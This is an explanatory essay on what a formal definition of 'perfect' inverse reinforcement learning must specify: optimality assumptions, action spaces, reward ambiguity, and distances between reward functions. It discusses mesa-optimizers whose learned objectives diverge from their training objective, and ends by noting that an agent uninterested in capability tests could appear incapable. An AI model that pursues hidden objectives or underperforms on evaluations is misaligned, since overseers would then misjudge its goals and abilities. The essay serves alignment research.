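# What a formal definition of inverse reinforcement learning must specify: optimality, action spaces and reward ambiguity

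## Perfect inverse reinforcement learning and the three questions it left open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a designer supplies a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each situation) and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it two years later. Researchers have since used it to model people and animals, and to teach machines tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe.

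In 2018 and 2019, two groups of researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, used inverse reinforcement learning for another purpose, which was to describe what a trained system appears to want. They described this as the reward function that "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour. Neither group explained what would make the procedure perfect. A reader of the second group's paper objected that the phrase left three questions unanswered, and one of its authors agreed. Anyone who uses the phrase as a definition still has to answer them.

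### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations an agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state for every state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, 2016) calls everything except the reward function the "environment".

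A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy moves from state to state and picks up a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Its return is the discounted sum of them:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting makes early rewards count for more than late ones, and it keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. The transitions or the policy itself may be random, so we compare policies by their expected return, also called their value. A policy is optimal for a reward function when no other policy has a higher value.

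For example, an agent at a junction can go left to a café or right to a library, and it stays for good in whichever building it enters. There are three states and one decision. The agent receives a reward of c for each step in the café, l for each step in the library and nothing at the junction, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose the agent goes right. At step 0 it is still at the junction and receives nothing. At step 1 it is in the library and receives l, which discounting reduces to 0.9l. Step 2 adds 0.81l, step 3 adds 0.729l, and the series runs on without end. The sum of such a series is its first term divided by one minus the discount factor:

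Value of going right = 0.9l + 0.9²l + 0.9³l + … = 0.9l / (1 − 0.9) = 9l

The same calculation for the other road gives 9c, so going right is worth 9(l − c) more than going left. With l = 2 and c = 1, the library road is worth 18 and the café road 9. A reward at the junction would add the same amount to both and leave the difference unchanged. Someone who knows l and c can solve the forward problem, which is to predict which way a return-maximising agent will turn, from the sign of l − c.

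### The problem in reverse

Suppose the observer sees the agent turn right but doesn't know l or c. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the general task as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". Amin and Singh ask whether an observer who knows the environment and a policy that is optimal in it can deduce the reward function that makes the policy optimal. In both versions, the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. She also knows that the agent behaves optimally, and has to infer only the rewards.

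Ng and Russell treat three versions of the task, which differ in what the observer sees and how she can represent the reward. In the first, she knows the entire policy, there are finitely many states, and the reward function is a table with an entry for each state. The second allows infinite state spaces, where a table is impossible, by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the third, which they call the more realistic case, she does not know the policy and has only a finite set of observed trajectories. This is also the case closest to the position of an outside observer of a trained system, who has seen its behaviour only in the situations that have come up so far.

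The main reason to infer a reward function rather than copy a policy is that the reward function transfers to new situations. A policy covers the situations it was made for, while a reward function also ranks outcomes in situations the agent has never met. An observer who recovers the right one can therefore predict what a capable agent will do somewhere new, the kind of prediction the alignment researchers also wanted. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), quotes Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". He uses driving to show why one might learn it from people. A designer writing a reward function for a self-driving car by hand would have to list everything a good driver cares about and decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, but recordings of human drivers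 might yield those weights automatically.

In the junction example, a right turn is optimal under the reward function l = 5, c = 1. It is also optimal under l = c = 0, because the agent then gains nothing whatever it does. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy: many different reward functions make the same observed policy optimal. They added heuristics that prefer reward functions under which the observed policy clearly beats its rivals, which rules out the reward function that is zero everywhere. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces the problem as ill-posed because many reward functions can yield the same behaviour.

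According to The Gradient, they also named suboptimality in the agent's actions as an important problem for later research. So the original method relied on the assumption that the agent behaves optimally, which its inventors regarded as questionable, and on a rule for choosing among many answers, which they offered as a heuristic. The researcher has to supply both, because neither can be learned by watching the agent. She would still have to supply them if the method were "perfect" in the natural sense of having unlimited data and no errors of computation.

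### Where "perfect" came from

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research programme for training agents. A reward model learns a reward function from a user's feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to score well by that model. They see an advantage in separating these steps because anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for and can check whether the user intended it.

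The inference holds only if the agent optimises the reward function it trained on. Leike and colleagues list many reasons why it might not, so an agent with a correct reward model can still behave in ways nobody wanted. The rewards may be too sparse or of the wrong order of magnitude. Bad settings may stop training too early. The agent may explore too little or encounter inputs crafted by an adversary. Even agents that are provably Bayes-optimal, meaning that they make the best possible use of their prior beliefs and evidence, may fail to converge to the optimal policy because they don't explore enough.

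They call this discrepancy the reward-result gap. It is the difference between the reward model and the reward function "recovered with perfect inverse reinforcement learning" from the agent's policy. They describe the recovered function as the one the agent seems to be optimising. They cite Ng and Russell for the method but do not define "perfect".

This did little harm for Leike and colleagues' purposes. The reward-result gap is the last of five challenges they discuss, and their practical suggestion, that designers may have to adapt the reward model to the agent's particular weaknesses, doesn't require anyone to measure the gap. But the citation is a rather poor fit, because Ng and Russell's problem assumes that the agent behaves optimally, while Leike and colleagues introduced the gap mainly for agents that behave suboptimally after something went wrong in training.

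In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when training produces a system that is itself an optimiser. An optimiser, in their sense, internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The training process is such a search, which they call the base optimizer, and it selects by a criterion they call the base objective. If the trained system also runs a search, they call it a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word they chose as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective. The programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion training happened to find that led to good performance.

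Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is what the system appears to be optimising, judging by its behaviour. They "operationalize" the behavioral objective as the objective recovered from perfect inverse reinforcement learning, and a footnote credits the concept to Leike and colleagues. That 2018 paper cites the 2000 paper, which presents inverse reinforcement learning as a problem with many solutions, but none of the three papers defines "perfect".

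Only a system that performs search can have a mesa-objective. Almost anything has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap, whose behavioral objective would be to behave like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues also used the term to connect their worry to the earlier one about the reward-result gap, which they restated as the gap between the base objective and the behavioral objective. They argued that a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective causes such a gap. On their account, the mesa-objective determines the behavioral objective, so the behavioral objective is an outward sign of a mesa-objective that an observer usually can't see.

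In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger said that behaviour alone does not show whether a model searches for ways to achieve an objective or uses a collection of heuristics that produces the same results in training. The two kinds of model may act very differently in new situations. This was one of his reasons for defining an optimiser by its internal workings.

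On the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, one commenter on the paper argued that the distinction might be unnecessary because the behavioral objective might be all one needs. A tree behaves as if it were maximising the sunlight on its leaves, and that description predicts what the tree will do whether or not any search goes on inside it. One of the paper's authors replied that the description doesn't indicate when it will fail. Someone who knows that a system internally evaluates X to make decisions can expect failures where that evaluation becomes disconnected from the rest of the system. Both assumed that a system has a behavioral objective, and they disagreed about how much an observer can learn from it. That assumption is less secure if "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" fails to pick out a single objective.

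### The objection and the reply

The forum post originally followed its informal description of the behavioral objective with an operational definition that began "More formally". Those two words have since been removed. Another commenter quoted the sentence and called it "extremely far from a formal definition". The commenter did not know what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would be, and asked three questions about it. Does it assume that the agent is perfectly optimal, or can the agent have biases? How does one determine the action space? How does one break ties between reward functions that are equally good on the training data?

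The commenter granted that definitions are hard and had little objection to the idea itself, but was bothered by the phrase "more formally", which gave the sentence "a veneer of precision that it really doesn't have". This was partly because similar false precision about utility functions (numerical representations of what an agent prefers) had once confused the commenter for half a year.

One of the authors replied that the commenter was completely right and that he didn't think they had meant to have "more formally" there. The phrase is no longer in the forum post, and it isn't in the text of the paper. A shorter form, "formally", remains only in the authors' glossary on the web page for the paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Hubinger was a research fellow. The entry still reads: "Formally, the behavioral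 objective is the objective recovered from perfect inverse reinforcement learning."

This is surely a minor slip, but it is in the glossary, where a careful reader looks for the exact definition. Hubinger explained on AXRP that the paper introduced a lot of new terminology, and that he and his co-authors wanted readers to have a clear reference for what each word meant.

Removing two words addressed the complaint about tone but left the three questions open. Meanwhile, others began to build on the term. For example, one proposal in a later forum discussion would call an agent "intent aligned" if its behavioral objective meets a further condition, but this definition can't be more exact than the concept of a behavioral objective it relies on. Another proposal, meant to fix the problem, defines perfect inverse reinforcement learning by what an observer could infer from unlimited experiments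 on the agent.

### What the answers would change

The question about optimality arises in the setting for which Leike and colleagues coined their term. Designers want an agent that goes to the library, so they train it on l = 1 and c = 0. Training stalls, and the agent goes left to the café. An observer who assumes that the agent is optimal must conclude that it values the café at least as much as the library, so she reports a reward-result gap. An observer who allows for mistakes may conclude that the agent is pursuing exactly the reward function it was given but doing so badly, in which case there is no gap. The two observers see the same behaviour but assume different links from reward functions to policies. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, calls such a link a behavioural model in his doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*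 (2025).

The question about the action space is what else the agent could have done. Suppose the agent turns right, and the observer takes this as a sign that it prefers the library. Then she learns that the road to the café was closed. She can no longer infer anything about l and c from the right turn, since the agent would have gone right whatever their values were. In a two-road example the options are easy to list, but with a real system the observer has to decide what counts as an action. Leike and colleagues mention a motor movement and a keyboard stroke as typical actions, but one could also describe a system that types as choosing among words or whole messages. The choice of description matters because the observer infers the agent's preferences from the alternatives it rejected, and each description gives a different set of alternatives.

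Hubinger and colleagues give an example of a tie, in which an agent learns to navigate mazes where every door happens to be red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and a different objective gives 1 for reaching something red. An agent that always finds the door in the training mazes is optimal for both. The agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. If it has been pursuing doors, it heads for a blue door, and if it has been pursuing redness, it heads for a red object. If perfect inverse reinforcement learning sees only the training mazes, the behavioral objective it assigns to the agent depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines whether the observer expects the agent to be safe in the new maze.

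The junction has ties of the same kind. The agent goes to the library both when l = 1 and c = 0 and when l = 5 and c = 1. If we add a third road to a park worth 3 per step under either reward function, the agent goes to the park under the first but still goes to the library under the second. An observer who had picked one of the two arbitrarily would make a confident prediction that nothing she had seen supported.

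The three questions affect one another, so they can't be answered separately. Suppose an observer sees the agent turn right when both roads are open. If she assumes the agent acts optimally, she can rule out every pair in which the café is worth more than the library. If she allows for mistakes, those pairs become possible again, and the tie-breaking rule has to cover more candidates. If the road to the café had been closed, she couldn't have ruled out any pairs.

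## What a formal definition has to specify

Because the three questions affect one another, a definition has to address them together. One way to check that it does is to write perfect inverse reinforcement learning as a function, with an input, an output and a rule that leaves the observer nothing to decide. This requires six decisions: what the observer sees of the agent, what she already knows about the environment, what the reward may depend on, which behavioural model links rewards to policies, what form the answer takes, and when an answer counts as correct. The phrase "the objective recovered from perfect inverse reinforcement learning" settles at most the form of the answer, since "the objective" suggests a single reward function.

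### What the observer sees and knows

Unlimited data could mean that the observer has the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states it never reaches, or that she has endless recordings of the agent at work, which cover only the states it does reach. For example, an agent that always turns right at the junction never enters the café. If the café offered a choice of tables, only the whole policy would include the agent's choice.

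In a paper with the same title as the doctoral thesis, Skalse and Alessandro Abate assume that the observer knows the whole policy and that the policy depends only on the current state. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, start from "behavior", which they define as a probability distribution over histories of observations and actions. This definition suits a system with memory, whose next action may depend on more than its current situation.

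Skalse and Abate point out that an observer may or may not know the environment's transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor. She generally does have to know the states and actions, because a policy is a function from states to actions. The question about the action space therefore comes before the rest, since there is no policy to explain until the actions have been specified.

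The definition must also specify what the reward can depend on. In Ng and Russell's table, it depends only on the state. If it may also depend on the action, the observer at the junction could also explain the right turn by supposing that the agent likes turning right and doesn't care about libraries. If the two buildings were swapped, such an agent would still turn right, while one that wanted to reach the library would turn left.

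A reward can also depend on the whole transition, that is, on the state, the action and the next state. Within one environment this adds nothing, because one can replace the rewards for the possible next states with their average. Suppose the right-hand road is icy and leads to the library only 80% of the time, and the agent gets 10 for arriving there. A reward of 8 for turning right gives every policy the same value as the original reward does. But if the ice melts and the road always leads to the library, the original reward gives 10 for each right turn, while the substitute still gives 8. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the whole transition because some of their results compare environments.

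### From rewards to policies and back

The behavioural model is the centre of the definition. Skalse and Abate treat it as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the policy f(R) of an agent with that reward. Inverse reinforcement learning runs f backwards. Given an observed policy π, the candidates are all the reward functions that f sends to π:

f⁻¹(π) = { R : f(R) = π }

The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the observed policy. If it has more than one member, the reward is partially identifiable, because more observations of the same policy can't distinguish between the members.

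The observer needs to know f to infer the reward function from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent always turns right. If f returns the policy with the highest value, the library is worth at least as much as the café. If f returns the policy with the lowest value, the café is worth at least as much as the library. If f returns "turn right" for every reward function, as it would for a toy car with a jammed wheel, the observer learns nothing about l and c. The agent behaves identically in all three cases, so the observer can't determine from its behaviour which f to use. Jarrett and colleagues draw the same conclusion from what they call a "no free lunch" result: without assumptions about how the agent plans, one can't in general infer anything useful from its behaviour.

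Skalse and Abate use f to describe what a learning algorithm does in the limit of infinite data. The algorithm observes the policy that f assigns to the true reward function, and settles on some reward function to which f assigns the same policy. This is a reasonable reading of "perfect", but the algorithm may settle on any member of the feasible reward set. The description also assumes that the agent behaves as f describes. If it doesn't, the model is misspecified, and the true reward function may not be in the set.

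### Three standard behavioural models

Most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning use one of three behavioural models. All three are defined in terms of Q(s, a), the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. At the junction with l = 2 and c = 1, Q is 18 for turning right and 9 for turning left.

An optimal agent takes only actions with the highest Q, so it always turns right.

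A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action with some probability, and better actions with a higher one:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in the state. The number β sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal agent. Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, although it is the inverse of one. With β = 0.1, the agent turns right with probability e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^0.9), or about 71%.

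The third model is maximal causal entropy. Here the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities in a state. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action, and log 2, or about 0.69, when it tosses a fair coin between two. The weight α sets the size of the bonus. The policy that maximises this sum has the same exponential form as before, but with a "soft" value Qα that counts future bonuses as well as future rewards:

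Qα(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γα log Σ_b exp(Qα(s′, b)/α) ]

π(a | s) = exp(Qα(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Qα(s, b)/α)

If α = 10 and the agent's two actions inside each building make no difference, the bonuses in the café and the library are equal and cancel out. The agent then turns right 71% of the time, just as the Boltzmann-rational agent does.

The two noisy models differ when later mistakes would lose the agent a lot of reward. Suppose that at every step in the library the agent chooses between reading, worth 2, and daydreaming, worth nothing, while both actions in the café are worth 1. Under either noisy model, the agent daydreams about 45% of the time in the library. The Boltzmann-rational agent chooses its road as if it would never daydream, because Q is calculated for optimal behaviour later on, so it still turns right 71% of the time. The maximal causal entropy agent takes its own lapses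 into account, which makes the library only slightly better than the café, so it turns right only 51% of the time. Skalse and Abate defend the maximal causal entropy model as a description of bounded rationality with a similar case, in which a traveller takes a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with connections to miss.

Running the models backwards on the original junction gives these feasible reward sets:

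| Behavioural model | Agent always turns right | Agent turns right 71% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | l > c, or l ≥ c if ties count | l = c |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 0.1 | none | l − c = 1 |
| Maximal causal entropy, α = 10 | none | l − c = 1 |

If an observer sees an agent turn right 71% of the time and assumes it is optimal, she must conclude that it is indifferent between left and right, since an optimal agent with a preference would always turn the same way. If she assumes one of the noisy models instead, she can calculate the exact difference between the two rewards.

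The optimal model needs a convention about ties, because an agent with l = c has many optimal policies and f can return only one output. Skalse and Abate let f return the set of all optimal actions in each state. Under this convention, an agent that only ever turns right must have l strictly greater than c. Any other fixed convention loses information. For example, if the agent turns right when indifferent, it behaves the same at l = c as at l = 2 and c = 1, although turning left is optimal only when l = c. Ng and Russell's problem allows l = c for the same reason, since the observer sees just one optimal policy.

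### When an answer counts as correct

None of the three models lets the observer recover the reward function exactly, so none could meet a definition that required this. Such a definition would also be stricter than most uses need. Skalse and Abate note that someone who only wants to imitate an agent needn't care whether the inferred reward is the agent's own, provided that it helps the imitation. The standard matters more when the aim is to learn the agent's goals. This is Skalse and Abate's main concern, and it is also the purpose of the phrase in the 2018 and 2019 papers.

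Skalse and Abate compare two standards for when reward functions are equivalent. The weaker one requires them to have the same optimal policies. The stronger one also requires them to rank all other policies in the same order. For example, the junction could have a third road, leading to a park. Reward function A gives 3 per step in the library, 2 in the café and 1 in the park. Reward function B gives 3 in the library, 1 in the café and 2 in the park. Going to the library is the only optimal policy under both, but they disagree about which of the other two roads is better. This matters if the library closes or the agent isn't capable enough to find it. Skalse and Abate prove that reward functions with the same optimal policies but different orderings exist in every environment except one with a single state and two actions.

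Both standards are pass-or-fail, so they treat a tiny error the same as a complete reversal of the agent's preferences. Regret measures the size of an error as the value lost under the true reward when somebody optimises the inferred one. Suppose A is the true reward function and B the inferred one. Moving from the café to the park is an improvement under B, but under A it lowers the agent's value from 18 to 9. The best policy under A is worth 27 and the worst 9, so the move loses half of the full range of 18.

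Euclidean distance, which treats two tables of rewards as points in space and measures the straight line between them, does not reliably predict regret. Multiplying every entry of A by 100 leaves the agent's ordering of policies unchanged, yet the new table is about 370 units from the old one. The distance can also be small when the orderings are opposite. If A is divided by 1,000, the result is less than 0.01 from its negative, under which the best policy becomes the worst.

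Skalse and Abate therefore construct a family of distances called STARC ("standardised reward comparison"), which first remove the differences that don't affect the ordering. The construction has three steps.

The first step replaces each reward function by a standard version. One way to do this is to pick any policy π, compute its value V(s) from each state, and set the new reward for taking action a in state s to

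E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

This is how much the agent gains by taking a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. At the three-way junction, let π choose among the roads at random. Under A the roads to the library, café and park are worth 27, 18 and 9, an average of 18, so the new rewards for taking them are 9, 0 and −9. Under B the new rewards are 9, −9 and 0. Inside the buildings every new reward is zero. This step removes potential shaping, along with any change that leaves each action's expected reward the same.

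The second step divides each standardised function by its length, which removes differences of scale. A function that is zero everywhere stays zero. The third step measures the distance between the results. Skalse and Abate use half the Euclidean distance, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The distance is 0.5 between A and B, 0 between A and 100 times A, and 1 between A and its negative.

The reason to prefer this measure is that it bounds regret from both sides. Let J be the value of a policy under the reward function in its subscript. Then there is a constant U such that, whenever policy π₂ is at least as good as π₁ according to B,

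J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_A − min J_A) · d(A, B)

A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss. There is also a constant L such that, for some pair of policies of this kind, the loss is at least L times the same product, so a large distance means a large loss is possible. Skalse and Abate prove both bounds for every STARC distance, and also that any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions order all policies the same way.

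By this standard, how much partial identifiability matters depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If an optimal agent always goes to the library, A and B both remain in the feasible reward set, so the observer's error may be 0.5 or more. A Boltzmann-rational agent with reward function A and β = 0.1 goes to the café 26% of the time and to the park 11%, so the observer can infer from its mistakes that it prefers the café to the park. Skalse and Abate show more generally that, under either noisy model, all members of a feasible reward set are at distance zero from one another, provided that the model is correct.

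Both equivalence relations and the STARC distances are defined for one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor, so two reward functions at distance zero may order policies differently in another environment. This restriction matters a good deal for alignment. The observer of Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent wants to know what the agent will do when the doors are blue, but she could meet a standard of success that covers only the training mazes and still be unable to predict this. A definition meant for such predictions has to name the environments in which the inferred reward must be right.

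### Sets as answers, and data with gaps

One way to avoid choosing among equally good reward functions is to return all of them. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) traces this approach to work in 2021 that made the feasible reward set the goal and postponed choosing a single reward. A perfect procedure could then be exact, since the set is uniquely defined even when the reward is not. The definition could instead require a probability distribution over reward functions, but it would then have to include a prior distribution, and two observers with different priors would get different answers from the same agent.

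Lazzati and colleagues study the offline setting, in which the observer has only recordings and can't run further tests. They found the earlier definition of the feasible reward set unsuitable for this setting because it required the agent's policy to be optimal in every state, and the observer doesn't know what the agent would do in states it never visits. Their own definition requires only that the policy have the highest possible value from the starting distribution, so what the agent would do in states it never visits makes no difference. In the café with a choice of tables, the older definition would constrain the rewards for the tables even for an agent that always goes to the library.

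She may still not know where the untaken actions lead. Suppose she has only seen the agent turn right, and the left-hand road disappears behind a hill. If that road goes to the café, she can infer from the right turn that l ≥ c, but if it loops round to the library, she can infer nothing. More recordings of right turns won't help her decide which is the case, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that with gaps of this kind in her knowledge, the feasible reward set is not learnable even from infinite data.

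They replace the feasible set with two sets that can be learned. The sub-feasible set contains the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour in every environment consistent with the recordings, and the super-feasible set contains those that fit it in at least one. At the junction, the super-feasible set includes every possible l and c, because the hidden road might lead to the library. The sub-feasible set includes only pairs in which l is at least as large as both c and zero. l must be at least zero because the hidden road might lead back to the junction, letting the agent circle forever for a reward of zero. The true feasible set lies between the two, and no learnable sets bound it more tightly. All three sets are the same when the data cover every action in every state.

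For finite data, Lazzati and colleagues count an algorithm as successful if, with probability at least 1 − δ, both estimated sets lie within ε of the true ones, where ε and δ are small numbers. They define the distance between two sets as the largest distance from any member of either set to the other set. One of their algorithms also ensures, with high probability, that the smaller estimated set contains only feasible reward functions and the larger one contains every feasible reward function, but it needs more data to do so.

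With unlimited recordings, ε and δ can shrink to zero, but the gap between the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets remains. So if "perfect" refers to the recordings rather than to the whole policy, the best possible answer is often a pair of sets, which reflects what the observer can know but is awkward to call "the behavioral objective".

### Separating the standard from the description

Jarrett and colleagues pose a different question, because they are concerned with people such as doctors, whose decisions vary between institutions in ways that a reward function alone would describe badly. They start with a planner F, which maps a list of parameters to behaviour. The parameters can include rewards and a discount factor, but also biases such as mistaken beliefs about the environment. The researcher fixes some of them, the normative parameters, as a standard. She infers the rest, the descriptive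 parameters, from behaviour with an inverse planner G. Applying G and then F to the observed behaviour gives the closest behaviour that her parameters can express.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, only the reward is descriptive. But a researcher can also fix the reward at what a doctor ought to pursue and ask how consistently, or how optimistically, a particular doctor pursues it. In the junction example, the agent's turning right 71% of the time determines only the product β(l − c), which is 0.1. An observer who stipulates β = 0.1 infers that l − c = 1, and one who stipulates l − c = 1 infers that β = 0.1, each using all the information in the behaviour.

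This division fits the reward-result gap rather well, because the designers already have a reward function that they could hold fixed as the standard while asking how the agent falls short of it. Jarrett and colleagues also offer their parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, not as a description of what goes on in a doctor's head. The behavioral objective has the same status, since it also concerns only how a system appears. The drawback is that an as-if interpretation depends on the standard somebody chose, so a system would have a behavioral objective only relative to a planner and a set of fixed parameters.

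### Two tests for a definition

A definition of perfect inverse reinforcement learning should assign a behavioral objective to every system, or else specify which systems have none. Without further rules, the models above fail to meet this requirement in different ways. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, no finite rewards fit an agent that always turns right, because any finite rewards would make it turn left occasionally. There is no closest fit either, since the fit keeps improving as l − c grows. The definition would have to limit the size of the rewards or state that such an agent has no behavioral objective.

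The optimal model has the opposite problem. As Lazzati and colleagues remark, one can always make an observed agent optimal by assigning a reward of 0 to the actions it takes and −1 to all others. This is almost the same as giving the bottle cap the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Such a reward only restates the observed behaviour and gives no predictions for states in which the agent has not been observed. Passing the test therefore shows little unless the definition also excludes such answers or makes clear that they are among many.

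The answer also shouldn't depend on arbitrary features of the description. For example, under the optimal model, l = 2 and c = 1 differ from l = 200 and c = 100 only in the choice of units, so a definition that returns only one pair adds a distinction that isn't in the agent. Returning a class of equivalent reward functions avoids this.

Descriptions of actions are harder to deal with. Suppose the right-hand road has two lanes, and the agent that turns right 71% of the time uses them equally. An observer who counts two actions, left and right, and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 0.1 infers that l − c = 1. If she instead counts each lane as a separate action, for three in total, she infers that l − c is about 0.23, even though the agent and the road are the same. Under the optimal model she would conclude that l = c either way.

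## If the agent is assumed to be optimal

The optimal model is the oldest of the three standard behavioural models, and an observer can test any candidate reward function against it with a short piece of algebra. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and Amin and Singh restate the result as a theorem. If rewards depend only on the state, a policy π is optimal exactly when

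(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_a is the table of transition probabilities for an agent that takes action a in every state, with current states as rows and next states as columns. P_π is the same kind of table for an agent that follows π. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The left-hand side has one number per state, and none may be negative.

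### Where the condition comes from

The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value V of following π from each state. V is the current reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so V = R + γP_πV. Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP_π)V = R, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. It equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so V adds up the discounted rewards expected after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on.

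*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's condition from Bellman's criterion for optimality. A policy is optimal exactly when the agent could not do better in any state by taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. Taking a once in state s and then following π is worth R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. R(s) is the same for every action and γ is positive, so neither affects the comparison, which reduces to P_πV ≥ P_aV. Substituting the formula for V gives the condition.

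Checking single departures is enough. If a longer series of departures did better, one could cancel the last of them at no cost, then the one before it, and end up back at π without having lost anything. (Departures in the distant future hardly count, because of the discounting.)

The rewards are 0 at the junction, c in the café and l in the library. For an agent that always turns right, the values of these three states are 9l, 10c and 10l. Turning right leads to the library and turning left leads to the café, so the condition at the junction is 10(l − c) ≥ 0. Inside the buildings, every action leaves the agent where it is, so the condition reduces to 0 ≥ 0. The observer therefore learns only that l ≥ c.

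Suppose every state has the same reward k. Every policy is then worth k/(1 − γ) from every state, which is 10k when γ is 0.9. Since all next states have the same value, both sides of the comparison are always equal, and the constant reward passes the test for any policy in any environment. More experiments on the agent can't rule it out either. Amin and Singh also point out that no method could always be right about both agents with a constant reward and agents with real preferences. An agent with a constant reward may do anything, including going to the library every time, so a method that always recognised such agents would be wrong about some agents that really do prefer the library.

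The condition also applies to an agent that randomizes its actions. If it turns right 90% of the time, the expected value of its next state is 0.9 × 10l + 0.1 × 10c, or 9l + c. This must be at least 10l, the value of always turning right, so c ≥ l. It must also be at least 10c, the value of always turning left, so l ≥ c. Therefore l = c, as for the agent that turned right 71% of the time.

### Mistakes read as preferences

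This conclusion doesn't depend on the figure of 90%. An agent that turned right 99.99% of the time would also have to value the two places equally, while one that never turned left could value the library a thousand times more. One left turn in ten thousand therefore makes the observer conclude that the agent has no preference, although most people would take the 9,999 right turns as good evidence that it has one.

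Many of the causes Leike and colleagues list for the reward-result gap would produce such mistakes, or worse ones. An agent that explored too little to find the library will seem to like the café at least as much, like the one whose training stalled. An agent that wanders at random because its rewards were too sparse to learn from will seem indifferent between all its options. Ng and Russell's condition includes the environment, the policy and the rewards, but nothing that represents what the agent knows or had a chance to learn, so R has to account for any shortfall in its behaviour.

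If the agent is assumed to be optimal, the feasible reward set contains the reward function used in training exactly when the agent is optimal for that function. Designers who report a reward-result gap whenever the training reward is missing from the set are therefore reporting only that the agent scores below the maximum. The inference also attributes a different goal to the agent, which is a mistake if the agent scores below the maximum because its training stalled.

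The difference affects what the designers should do next. Better training, or perhaps a signpost, would help an agent that is trying to reach the library and can't find it, but a signpost would only make it easier for an agent whose goal is the café to avoid the library.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a measure of goals has to separate being directed at a goal from being able to reach it. One of their examples is a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so no behaviour open to it is better than any other. In Ng and Russell's condition, P_a then equals P_π for every action, the left-hand side is zero, and every reward function satisfies the condition. An observer who knows that the stone can't move learns nothing about what it wants, as when the road to the café was closed. But if she thinks that it could have rolled towards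 the cheese, she infers that it would rather stay where it is.

The optimal model can therefore describe a very limited agent, if the observer includes all the agent's limits in her description of the environment. She will mistake any limit she leaves out for a preference.

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that tries to find an agent's limits by experiment. The experimenters test the agent in controlled environments to estimate what it can do, compute the best behaviour possible with those capabilities, and use this as the standard. If the tests showed that the agent at the junction couldn't read signs, its trips to the café would no longer count as evidence that it prefers the café. This seems a clear improvement, but it relies on the agent making an effort during the tests. An agent with no interest in them would look incapable, and the experimenters would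 then attribute behaviour it had chosen to a lack of ability.

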